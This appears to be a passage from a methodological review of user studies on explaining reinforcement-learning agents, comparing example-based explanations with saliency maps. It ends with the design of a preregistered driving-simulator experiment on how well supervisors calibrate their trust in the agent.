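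Among studies of agents, the Pac-Man experiment by Iyer and colleagues used an especially distant proxy. Participants matched saliency frames to a clip, which they could do without knowing whether the agent played sensibly. The researchers also scored participants' explanations of Pac-Man's movements by how well they agreed with the saliency maps. This favours the maps, because someone who repeated a misleading map would score well.

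#### Objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, and they propose the measures below. The first five rows are for people who debug an agent, and the last two are for people who work with one. Gyevnar and Towers propose timing people in both settings.

| Measure | What researchers score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predictions of the agent's next one or more actions | Can be easy to guess and explains little of a long run |
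| Goal | Choice of the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Choice of what the agent will try to achieve next | Has no agreed definition |
| Counterfactual policy | Identification of a change that would make the agent act differently | The smallest such change takes a lot of computation to verify |
| Time taken | Time per answer or task | Very noisy |
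| Task completion | Score that the person or team achieves | Can be high without an explanation |
| Conflict | How often team members get in each other's way or attempt the same job | Difficult to measure |

All of these are better than asking people whether they feel they understand an agent. But none measures calibration directly, because none compares people's trust before the agent succeeds with their trust before it fails. An experiment could use several of them without showing whether a supervisor would know when to step in.

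The word "objective" can also cause confusion. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for tests that involve no people, such as hiding the features that an explanation ranks as most important and checking how far the agent's output changes. The paper classifies people's predictions of an agent as subjective, whereas Gyevnar and Towers treat them as a basic objective measure.

Xiong and colleagues avoid human judges partly because people may reward an explanation for being persuasive. This is a reasonable worry, but their tests can't show whether an explanation helps anyone. The tests also work only for methods that score parts of the agent's input, so they can't compare saliency maps with prototypes.

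#### Wrong by a little or by a lot

Even a good prediction task can hide differences if researchers mark each answer simply as right or wrong, because this counts small and large errors equally. In the earlier example of a car on an empty road, the agent assigned a value of 51 to holding its speed and 52 to accelerating, so a prediction that it would hold its speed would be only slightly wrong. When the car ahead braked hard, the agent assigned 40 to braking and −60 to holding its speed, so the same prediction would be badly wrong.

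Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, used a finer score that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed:

loss in value = value of the agent's action − value of the predicted action

The two errors in the driving example would score 1 and 100. The values are the agent's own estimates, so the score measures how well a person understands the agent, not whether the agent's action was wise.

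Hamid and colleagues tested two versions of an explanation on 69 people, who each made 17 predictions about an agent playing an expanded form of noughts and crosses. When predictions were marked right or wrong, results for the two versions differed visibly on only one prediction, but a finer score showed differences on six. In three of the six, a list of the top five moves the agent had considered on its previous turn seemed to help. In the other three, people still chose moves from the list even though the game had changed course and the list was out of date. More than a third of the people who had the list said it was useful.

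Marking people's predictions only as right or wrong tends to make explanations look equally good or bad, because it ignores how serious each mistake is. Iyer and colleagues marked predictions of Pac-Man's next move this way and found almost no difference between saliency frames and screenshots, but people could still have made more serious mistakes with one than with the other.

### How often the agent fails

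Most agents that people would trust to drive a car succeed far more often than they fail. Experimenters usually show participants a much higher proportion of failures than a supervisor would see, because 20 scenes with a realistic failure rate might include none. This inflated failure rate changes which group gets the higher score.

The three invented groups from the start of the comparison show how. If f is the share of situations in which the agent fails, then

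share of correct judgements = (1 − f) × share of successes trusted + f × share of failures caught

Group A trusted 90% of successes and caught 30% of failures, while group C trusted 70% and caught 60%. With one failure in ten, group A scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and group C scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69.

| Group | d′ | Score when half the cases fail | Score when one in ten fails |
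|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 60% | 84% |
| B | 1.37 | 75% | 79% |
| C | 0.78 | 65% | 69% |
| Someone who trusts every decision | 0 | 50% | 90% |

The more distrustful group C scores higher than group A only if the agent fails in more than 40% of cases. A high failure rate, such as half of all cases, therefore favours explanations that make people suspicious, while a low one favours those that make people trusting. Group B is much better than either at spotting failures, but it also scores lower than group A when the agent fails in fewer than 20% of cases. When failures are rare, someone who never doubts the agent gets the highest score in the table.

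A simple percentage also counts every mistake as equally serious. In 100 situations with ten failures, group A would miss seven failures and reject nine good decisions, while group C would miss four and reject 27. Group C's caution would be worth it if a missed failure did more than six times as much harm as a needless takeover. This is very likely when a car is about to hit someone but less likely when it is about to choose a slow lane.

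In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and people were right about 74% of the time with examples and 73% with ingredient lists. If they had responded the same way to an AI that was wrong half the time, the figures would have been about 71% and 65%, a clear advantage for examples. With an AI that was wrong one time in ten, they would have been about 77% and 78%.

The car in Vamshi and Yang's prototype study failed in half of the 20 scenes. A single overall score would have favoured the more suspicious group, which may well have been those who saw prototypes. Vamshi and Yang avoided the worst of this problem by reporting results for safe and unsafe scenes separately. The kind of failure they used is a more serious problem.

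### Failures that look strange

Every failure in that study took place on the track with unfamiliar roads and red obstacles, so a participant could have judged every scene correctly without understanding the agent, just by following the rule "if it looks odd, it isn't safe".

The prototypes gave one group pictures of the ordinary track to compare each scene with, which may have made it easier to see what was strange about the failing scenes. This biases the comparison towards prototypes, because a saliency map marks parts of the current scene without showing what a normal one looks like.

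The study left out ordinary-looking scenes where the agent fails and strange-looking scenes where it succeeds, both of which a supervisor needs to judge. If all four combinations of appearance and outcome had appeared equally often, someone who predicted failure whenever a scene looked strange would have been right only half the time, with a d′ of 0. On the road, such a person would take over whenever the car met an unfamiliar but harmless road surface and would not intervene when it misjudged an ordinary bend.

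An experiment would instead unfairly favor saliency maps if every failure came from an agent that steered by a billboard on an otherwise normal road. Prototypes of normal roads might then only reassure people. Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout study was somewhat like this, because the flawed agent depended on a few pixels in a fixed place.

### Groups that differ in more than the explanation

A fair comparison changes only the explanation. This is hard with examples and saliency maps because they usually come from different programs and appear in different media.

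#### Preparation and format

Designers often choose prototypes by hand and can reject any that look confusing, whereas saliency maps usually come straight from a program, perhaps with settings that suit a different game. This difference biases the comparison towards examples. Huber, Limmer and André found that changing how SARFA altered the image could make it better than a random map instead of worse, so an unsuitable setting could make the whole method look useless. The original prototype study by Kenny and colleagues is open to this bias because it compared hand-picked prototypes with standard methods.

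Towers and colleagues compared videos with still saliency maps, so the explanations differed in format as well as content. Because format can matter as much as content, their result can't show that examples are better than highlighting, though it is a fair test of the explanations as designers would probably use them.

#### Explanations that contain the answer

Some explanations nearly state what participants have to predict. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a test of predicting the agent's next action is unfair if an explanation contains that action. They raise the same problem for tests that ask what would change the agent's decision, when an explanation shows such a change. If a driver sees that the road closely matches a prototype labelled "turn left", predicting a left turn requires little thought, whereas a heat map over the same road has no such label. Next-action tests therefore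 favour labelled prototypes, even if people with heat maps would be just as good at noticing a bad turn.

The online studies of CW-Net have a milder form of this problem, because a concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" already suggests that the car will slow down.

#### A control group that gets reassurance

A black-box group should get no information that affects its trust, but researchers usually tell it something. Vamshi and Yang told theirs that the car had learned "from millions of simulations". They describe this text as a replacement for the prototype images, so apparently only the black-box group read it. The claim makes the car sound safe, and the black-box group overestimated its safety in the failing scenes. The text may have caused some of the overestimate that the prototypes appeared to correct, which would make prototypes look better than they are.

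#### A wrapper that changes the agent

Unlike generating a saliency map, adding PW-Net to an agent can change how it acts. If one group supervises the original agent and another supervises the version with PW-Net, the groups' results may differ because one agent is better or easier to predict.

In Car Racing, the change is small, with Vamshi and Yang's agent scoring 220.91 and the original 219.56. In Pong, however, theirs scored 14.96 and the original 12.07, while PW-Net with hand-picked prototypes scored 10.72. Vamshi and Yang present some departure from the original policy as an advantage, because good prototypes may help the agent generalise, but that departure also makes experiments with people harder to interpret. The bias could be in either direction, since a stronger player gives people fewer failures to catch but may also use tactics they don't expect.

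The gap between the two wrapped Pong agents is also uncertain. Vamshi and Yang say they trained all the methods under identical conditions, but they took the PW-Net scores for Car Racing and Pong from the earlier paper. Some of the Pong gap could therefore come from the training runs rather than the prototypes. Their user study avoided the problem of different agents because both groups judged identical scenes.

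### Counting answers as if they were people

Recruiting people is expensive, so each participant usually judges many scenes. If 50 people each rate 20 scenes, the 1,000 ratings contain less information about people in general than 1,000 ratings from different people would. Someone who rates the first scene highly may simply be trusting, and will probably rate the next 19 highly too.

The size of this effect depends on the within-person correlation ρ, which is 0 if two ratings from the same person are no more alike than ratings from different people, and 1 if each person gives the same rating every time. For a comparison between separate groups, the effective number of ratings is

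N_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and m is the number of ratings from each person. If ρ is 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 ratings carry as much information as about 208 independent ones.

A test that treats all 1,000 observations as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. A difference between groups that appears to be three standard errors wide (p = 0.003) is really about 1.4 standard errors wide (p = 0.17). This mistake makes a chance advantage for either examples or saliency maps look real.

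Buçinca and colleagues seem to have treated repeated answers from the same person as independent in one of their tests. They report that people with explanations judged 74% of meals correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's advice (p = 0.02). The degrees of freedom they give imply that the test counted 2,016 answers from 84 people as separate observations. Even a within-person correlation of 0.05 would raise the p-value to about 0.12. Their comparison of examples with ingredient lists doesn't have this problem, because it treated each person as one unit.

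Towers and colleagues pooled 400 answers from 100 people for each type of explanation. If the correlation between one person's four answers were 0.2, the 400 would be equivalent to 250 independent answers. The gap of 30 percentage points between example videos and saliency maps would still be more than seven standard errors wide, so pooling does not undermine that result. Their finding that right answers took longer than wrong ones with next-action sentences (p = 0.029) is much less reliable. Some people are slow on every question, and each of them contributed four answers to the test. It was also one of four such tests, and four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p < 0.05 by luck.

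A small sample of scenes limits how far a result generalizes, just as a small sample of people does. If 50 participants all judge the same ten failures, recruiting another 500 won't show whether the result holds for other failures. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment, the set of cases that people saw explained about ten times as much of the variation in calibration as the introduction they received. Vamshi and Yang used one set of 20 scenes, so their result may depend heavily on those particular roads and obstacles.

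### Participants who misunderstand the explanation

Participants who click at random pull every group's score towards chance, which makes real differences harder to detect. Misunderstanding is a bigger problem when it affects only one group. A video of Pac-Man chasing a ghost needs almost no explanation, but a heat map makes sense only to someone who knows what the colours mean. Poor instructions will therefore tend to make examples look better than saliency maps.

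Towers and colleagues removed participants who got both introductory questions wrong and asked a comprehension question about each type of explanation, but several participants still said that the task or the explanations had confused them. The saliency maps could have done poorly partly because the survey did not explain them well enough. The survey also had no attention checks to catch people who rushed through it, though the researchers say they would add some next time. Vamshi and Yang do not mention any comprehension check.

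Participants can also pay attention and still misread an explanation, so passing an attention check doesn't show that they understood it. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 28 of their 313 online participants because of their answers to common-sense questions, such as the colour of the sky, which catch people who aren't reading.

### Choosing what to show and what to report

Researchers can also bias a comparison by choosing which moments to show. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which people watched two agents play a shooting game and tried to identify the malfunctioning one. The researchers chose clips in which the agent cleared all the enemies before they reached the bottom of the screen. This was sensible for testing whether explanations reveal a hidden flaw, but it removed the crashes and missed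 shots that might have given the flaw away. Showing only flawless play makes plain video look less useful, and any explanation more useful by comparison.

Greydanus and colleagues used Breakout agents that they couldn't tell apart by watching, which gave saliency maps the same advantage. A supervisor who watches an agent for weeks will see some of its mistakes and may need less help from explanations.

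Selective reporting can also distort the comparison after the experiment. A study might measure trust, satisfaction, accuracy, speed and confidence. If an explanation affects none of them and the measures are independent, there is still about a 23% chance that at least one will show p < 0.05. Researchers who emphasise that result and say little about the others will report a benefit that doesn't exist.

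The temptation to hide a result is probably greatest for researchers who are testing their own method. *How explainable AI affects human performance* examined 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps, and in 52% of them the main contribution was a new technical method and the user study was an addition to it. Many of the people who designed the experiments therefore had a reason to hope for a particular outcome, and they probably knew their own method better than the ones they compared it with. This doesn't show that any of them hid a result.

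Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to show that it beats the older one. In research on agents, the new method is often a kind of example and the older one a saliency map, which biases the comparison towards examples. Saliency researchers have the same incentive when they compare their maps with one another. The maps that Greydanus and colleagues invented helped students in the group's own Breakout study. When Puri and colleagues compared those maps with their own method, SARFA, chess players solved fewer puzzles with the Greydanus maps than with no map. The differences between chess and Breakout may explain much of this contrast, but nobody without a stake in either method has run both tests.

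## A study that could settle the question

None of the experiments described so far compared examples, saliency maps and no explanation on the same agent while measuring whether people trusted it in the right situations. An experiment with a simulated car could do this. Participants would first look at paused scenes and predict whether the car will get through them safely. They would then supervise the car as it drives, with the option to take control.

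The researchers preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, scenes, exclusion rules and planned analysis before recruiting anyone. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, warn that researchers tend to interpret every significant effect they find and sometimes rewrite their hypotheses to fit the data. They link these habits, along with small samples, to the results of a project that could replicate only 36 of 100 psychology studies. A published plan lets readers see which comparisons the researchers intended to make.

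### The car and the six groups

All participants supervise the same car running one fixed policy, so differences between groups can't come from the driving. The policy uses PW-Net even for participants who never see a prototype, so that the prototypes help produce every decision people judge. Saliency methods that alter the image can also explain this car's decisions.

Two panels of equal size sit beside the view of the road. If a panel has no explanation to show, it replays the last two seconds of driving, so the amount of material on the screen stays constant.

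| Group | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Replay | Replay |
| Examples | Matching examples | Replay |
| Saliency | Replay | Replay with saliency map |
| Both | Matching examples | Replay with saliency map |
| Irrelevant examples | Examples from another scene | Replay |
| Scrambled map | Replay | Replay with another scene's map |

One group sees both explanations because they might complement each other. If an example shows a bend beside a row of trees, a saliency map could show that the car is responding to the bend rather than the trees. The combination did not help people identify birds in Casolin and colleagues' experiment, but the AI in that experiment did not use the similar images in its calculation.

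### Placebo explanations

The groups with irrelevant examples and scrambled maps receive placebo explanations, which look real but carry no useful information about the scene. These groups are included because people might trust the car more, or study the road more carefully, just because they were given an explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more confident in their judgements about energy forecasts when given a written explanation, regardless of its content, though this result may not apply to people.

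*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that most studies use a group without explanations as the baseline, and describes a proposal to use placebo explanations instead. Using both is better. Shymanski and colleagues taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US pension, with real explanations, placebo explanations or no explanations. In a later test, people who had seen real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but their errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = 0.073). Comparing real explanations only with placebos would have made the benefit look more certain than it was. Participants found the real and placebo explanations equally satisfying.

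Placebos can also look like saliency maps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave one group maps that marked visually striking parts of a picture, whether or not the classifier had used them. In a task where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, people who had learned from the best real maps eventually predicted its answers 84% of the time, compared with 61% for people given placebo maps and 63% for people given no maps. The content of the real maps must therefore have made the difference.

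For the car, a program makes each placebo by taking the examples or map from another scene in which the car took the same action. If the action differed, the placebo could look obviously wrong and make people suspicious, as inaccurate explanations did in Kaufman and colleagues' simulated drives.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The examples and maps both appear as two-second videos, because a moving example would have an advantage over a still map. Neither shows what happened next, because showing the agent's later behaviour may have helped the example videos in the Ms. Pacman survey. Leaving it out may also remove part of what makes examples useful. Examples that show how earlier situations ended would need a separate experiment, with a control group that sees equally long clips of unrelated situations.

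In every group, a line of text names the car's current action. Without it, only people who saw labelled prototypes would have this information.

Participants see each paused scene for at least 20 seconds before they can answer, so nobody can skip the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used the same minimum in a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice.

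A program picks several prototypes for each action, then displays the two that PW-Net scores as most similar to the current scene. Each prototype's score appears beside it, because a poor match is supposed to warn the supervisor. Fixing this rule in advance prevents the researchers from choosing examples that happen to reveal the answer.

Choosing the map method is harder. Colin and colleagues found that computational tests of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people. The method that helped most with the husky and wolf images was the least useful of six on a set of everyday photographs, where no method did better overall than no explanation. The researchers therefore run a pilot with driving scenes, testing three map methods and three ways of choosing prototypes on 30 people each. The best map method and the best way of choosing prototypes go into the main experiment. The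 pilot tests the same number of each so that neither kind of explanation benefits from extra tuning.

Before the test, all participants watch the same three minutes of ordinary driving, so that those given examples aren't the only ones who know what normal roads look like. They then take a short quiz to check that they understand the task and the panels, and anyone who fails it twice leaves the study.

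### The scenes

The researchers build a pool of 160 scenes, with 40 in each of four categories. Each participant judges ten from each category.

| Appearance | Car succeeds | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Follows an ordinary bend | Takes an ordinary bend too fast |
| Novel | Crosses an unfamiliar road surface safely | Hits an unfamiliar obstacle |

Because success and failure are equally common in familiar and novel scenes, participants can't do well just by distrusting the car in novel ones. A separate group rates how familiar each scene looks, since the car's network may represent scenes as similar that people find different.

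Mishra and colleagues used a similar design. Their AI gave one assessment based on a car's photographs and another based on its specifications, and its overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Participants who saw both assessments still followed the advice more when the assessments agreed. The driving experiment could show whether people treat a scene's familiarity as evidence of safety when it isn't.

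The study also needs failures with different causes. Half should occur because the car relies on an irrelevant object such as a billboard, a mistake that a saliency map might reveal. The rest should occur because the car meets a situation far from its prototypes, which examples might reveal.

A large pool of scenes matters because some are much easier to judge than others. Mishra and colleagues found that the chance of a correct decision varied substantially between car listings but hardly at all between people. Brysbaert and Stevens write that recruiting more participants may never make up for having too few items.

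### Predicting, then supervising

In the first block, participants predict whether the car will get through the next 15 seconds safely. Predicting success counts as trusting the car. Participants don't find out whether they were right until the end of the experiment, so that they learn about the car from the explanations and not from the results.

The second block tests whether any improvement carries over to action. Participants supervise 60 situations of 30 seconds each, without pauses. The car fails in four, two that look familiar and two that look novel. Eight of the successes also look novel, so novelty alone still doesn't reliably predict failure. Real cars fail far less often, but a much lower rate would produce too few failures in half an hour to analyse. Each situation starts from a saved point, so an early takeover doesn't change later situations.

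Before each block, all participants learn roughly how often the car fails. How cautious they should be in general depends on this rate, as Berger and colleagues show with a model of advice-taking.

When a participant takes control, a backup program steers the car to safety and then hands it back to the agent. This keeps differences in people's skill with a keyboard from affecting the results. The researchers score three things:

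- **Crashes:** the share of the car's failures in which the participant did not take over in time.
- **Needless takeovers:** the share of the car's successes in which the participant took over anyway.
- **Time to act:** how many seconds remained, at the moment of takeover, before the backup program could no longer have prevented a crash.

On a real road, nobody can be sure that a takeover was unnecessary. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver who took over during a turn and whose passenger said the car would have made it, "but it looked scary". In a simulator, the researchers can replay the situation without the takeover and see what the car would have done.

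The failures trigger no alarm and leave two to eight seconds to act. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people may get better at responding through practice if they see the same few failures repeatedly, so the failures must vary.

Participants rate the explanations only at the end, and these ratings do not affect the main result. Such ratings can be misleading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation people were most likely to call helpful also raised their odds of accepting a wrong answer by 73%, compared with the second most helpful type.

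### Payment

Participants earn a basic wage and a bonus for good supervision, because a crash in a simulator would otherwise have no consequences for them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI and found that only 52 mentioned a bonus. The evidence on whether bonuses change behaviour is mixed. One experiment in the review found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust.

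A badly designed bonus can reward people for ignoring the explanations. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that studies traditionally pay participants for accurate final decisions, whether they worked out the answer themselves or followed the AI. It describes a payment scheme that balances the rewards for always and never following the AI.

The same idea works for supervising a car. In the first block, each correct prediction earns 5 pence. In the second, participants start with a £6 bonus and lose £1.40 for each crash and 10 pence for each needless takeover. Someone who never takes over has four crashes, and someone who takes over every time makes 56 needless takeovers, so each loses £5.60. Someone who prevents three of the four crashes with six needless takeovers loses only £2, so the scheme rewards attention.

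The quiz includes a question about these rules, since a bonus can't motivate people who misunderstand it. Only five of the papers Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how the researchers explained the payment.

### The statistical model

The main analysis estimates how likely a person is to trust the car in a particular scene. For the comparison of examples with no explanation, the model is

logit P(trust) = β₀ + β₁ × success + β₂ × examples + β₃ × (success × examples) + person + scene

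The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half. "Success" is 1 if the car will succeed and 0 if it will fail. "Examples" is 1 for people who see examples and 0 for those with no explanation. The full model has similar terms for the other groups.

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more people without explanations trust the car when it is about to succeed than when it is about to fail. β₂ measures how much examples change trust in scenes where the car will fail. β₃, the interaction, measures how much examples widen or narrow the gap between trust in successes and trust in failures. This is the calibration effect, because a supervisor needs that gap to be as wide as possible. If examples raised trust by the same amount on the logit scale in both kinds of scene, β₃ would be 0, even if the increase were large.

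Suppose that, of the three invented groups from the start of the comparison, group A had no explanation, group B saw examples and group C saw saliency maps.

| Group | Successes trusted | Failures trusted | Change in trust in failures (β₂) | Interaction (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no explanation | 90% | 70% | – | – |
| B: examples | 80% | 30% | −1.69 | 0.88 |
| C: saliency maps | 70% | 40% | −1.25 | −0.10 |

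In this invented case, only the examples improved calibration.

Mishra and colleagues' results show why measuring accuracy alone isn't enough. People who saw the separate assessments and written explanations made correct decisions 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the AI's overall advice. But they also accepted more advice, whether it was correct (77.4% versus 67.8%) or wrong (64.6% versus 56.2%). These rates give a d′ of 0.38 with the assessments and explanations and 0.31 without them, so people who saw them were barely better at telling good advice from bad. They made more correct decisions mainly because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right.

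The "person" and "scene" terms are random effects, which allow some people to be more trusting and some scenes to look safer than others. The full model also lets the gap between successes and failures vary by person, and the effect of each explanation vary by scene. Without these terms, the analysis would treat repeated answers as independent. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used a simpler version, with random effects for participants and questions, to test explanations of a program that plans sequences of actions.

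Replacing the logit with the normal curve used to calculate d′ makes the result easier to compare with other studies, because the interaction becomes a difference in d′. Samara (2026) explains how to do this in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*. For group B, the difference would be 0.61 (1.37 minus group A's 0.76).

### How many people the study needs

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies (88%) reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The calculation is simplest with one score per person, such as the percentage of correct predictions in the first block. Half of the scenes in that block end in failure, so a person who always or never trusts the agent scores 50%.

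The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists). If σ is 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference requires about 36 people per group, and detecting a 5-point difference requires about 142. Groups of 25, like those in Vamshi and Yang's prototype study, can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

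The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption. Mishra and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and at that level about 84 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. But their participants judged car prices rather than driving, so 15 is safer until the pilot gives a better figure.

Testing several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The five that matter most are examples against saliency maps, and each of the two against no explanation and against its own placebo. Dividing the 5% significance level by five gives 1% for each test.

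| Difference to detect | People per group, one comparison | People per group, five comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 54 |
| 5 points | 142 | 212 |

The stricter level therefore requires about 50% more people. Six groups of 212 make 1,272 participants. Paying each about £15 for a session of a little over an hour would cost roughly £19,000. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, but it is far more than most studies of agents have spent.

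This formula ignores the variation between scenes. Before recruiting, the researchers should use the pilot data to simulate the experiment many times, with different people and scenes, and count how often the model detects a true effect. Brysbaert and Stevens recommend simulation because it works for any design.

The second block is less sensitive because each person sees only four failures, or 848 across a group of 212 people. If the within-person correlation is 0.2, these are equivalent to about 530 independent observations, enough for a single comparison to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points in crash rate. The experiment could miss a smaller benefit, even one that could save lives on real roads.

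### What each position predicts

The researchers write down the following predictions in advance, so that nobody can reinterpret an unwelcome result afterwards.

| Position | Predictions in the first block | Predictions in the second block |
|---|---|---|
| Examples work better | Examples widen the gap in trust more than saliency maps, no explanation or irrelevant examples do | Fewer crashes with examples, without more needless takeovers |
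| Saliency maps work better | Maps widen the gap more than examples, no explanation or scrambled maps do | Fewer crashes with maps, without more needless takeovers |
| Explanations mostly raise agreement | Trust rises in successes and failures alike, and placebos have much the same effect as real explanations | Fewer takeovers of both kinds, and as many crashes or more |

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests what the sceptics' result might look like. Explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. People's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

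Some results would support a narrower version of one of these positions. If examples helped only with failures in unfamiliar-looking scenes, they would probably be working as a reminder of what normal roads look like. A driver could get the same help from a warning that the car is somewhere unfamiliar. If maps helped only when the car depended on an irrelevant object, they would be more useful to engineers looking for that kind of flaw than to drivers. If either explanation improved predictions but not live supervision, people might understand it but need too long to read it while the car is moving.

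#### No meaningful difference

Lakens (2017) points out that a result that is not statistically significant does not show that two explanations work equally well. For example, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which had 27 participants, found no significant evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right. The odds ratio for this interaction was 0.83, where 1 means no interaction, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.86. The data were therefore compatible with a large effect in either direction, and the researchers advise caution.

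The driving study therefore needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* recommends first deciding on the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large. For the first block, a reasonable limit is 5 points, or two more correct predictions out of 40. The researchers would conclude that examples and saliency maps do not differ meaningfully if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points. With 212 people per group, they would have about a 93% chance of reaching this conclusion if the true difference were zero. For crashes, the limit would have to be about 10 percentage points, because the second block is less precise.

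If the interval crosses one of these limits and also includes zero, the experiment has not settled the question, and the researchers should say so.

### Experts, long use and other cars

Most participants would be ordinary drivers recruited online, so the results might not apply to professional safety drivers or engineers. Peters and Carman found that 68% of 220 papers drew conclusions about people in general or about all contexts, usually without explaining why their samples were large enough. Peters and Carman recommend asking participants about their technical background, because people who already know saliency maps may respond differently to the maps.

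Skill at the task can matter too. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, compared with saliency maps, examples seemed to make the more able participants more willing to accept correct advice, but also more willing to give up their own correct answers. The evidence for both effects was weak, and the benefit did not appear among less able participants. A separate study of a few dozen safety drivers could detect only large differences, but it would show whether experts respond in the same general way.

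A session of about an hour also can't show how supervisors change over months. They might learn to read saliency maps with practice, as Iyer and colleagues' participants seemed to within a single experiment. They might also get used to prototypes and stop looking at them, or become less attentive after hundreds of uneventful trips. To find out, researchers would have to bring the same people back every week and test them on new failures each time.

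The result would also be limited to one policy and one set of roads. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more of them. Another laboratory should therefore repeat the experiment with new scenes and a differently trained car, ideally one whose developers have no stake in either kind of explanation.
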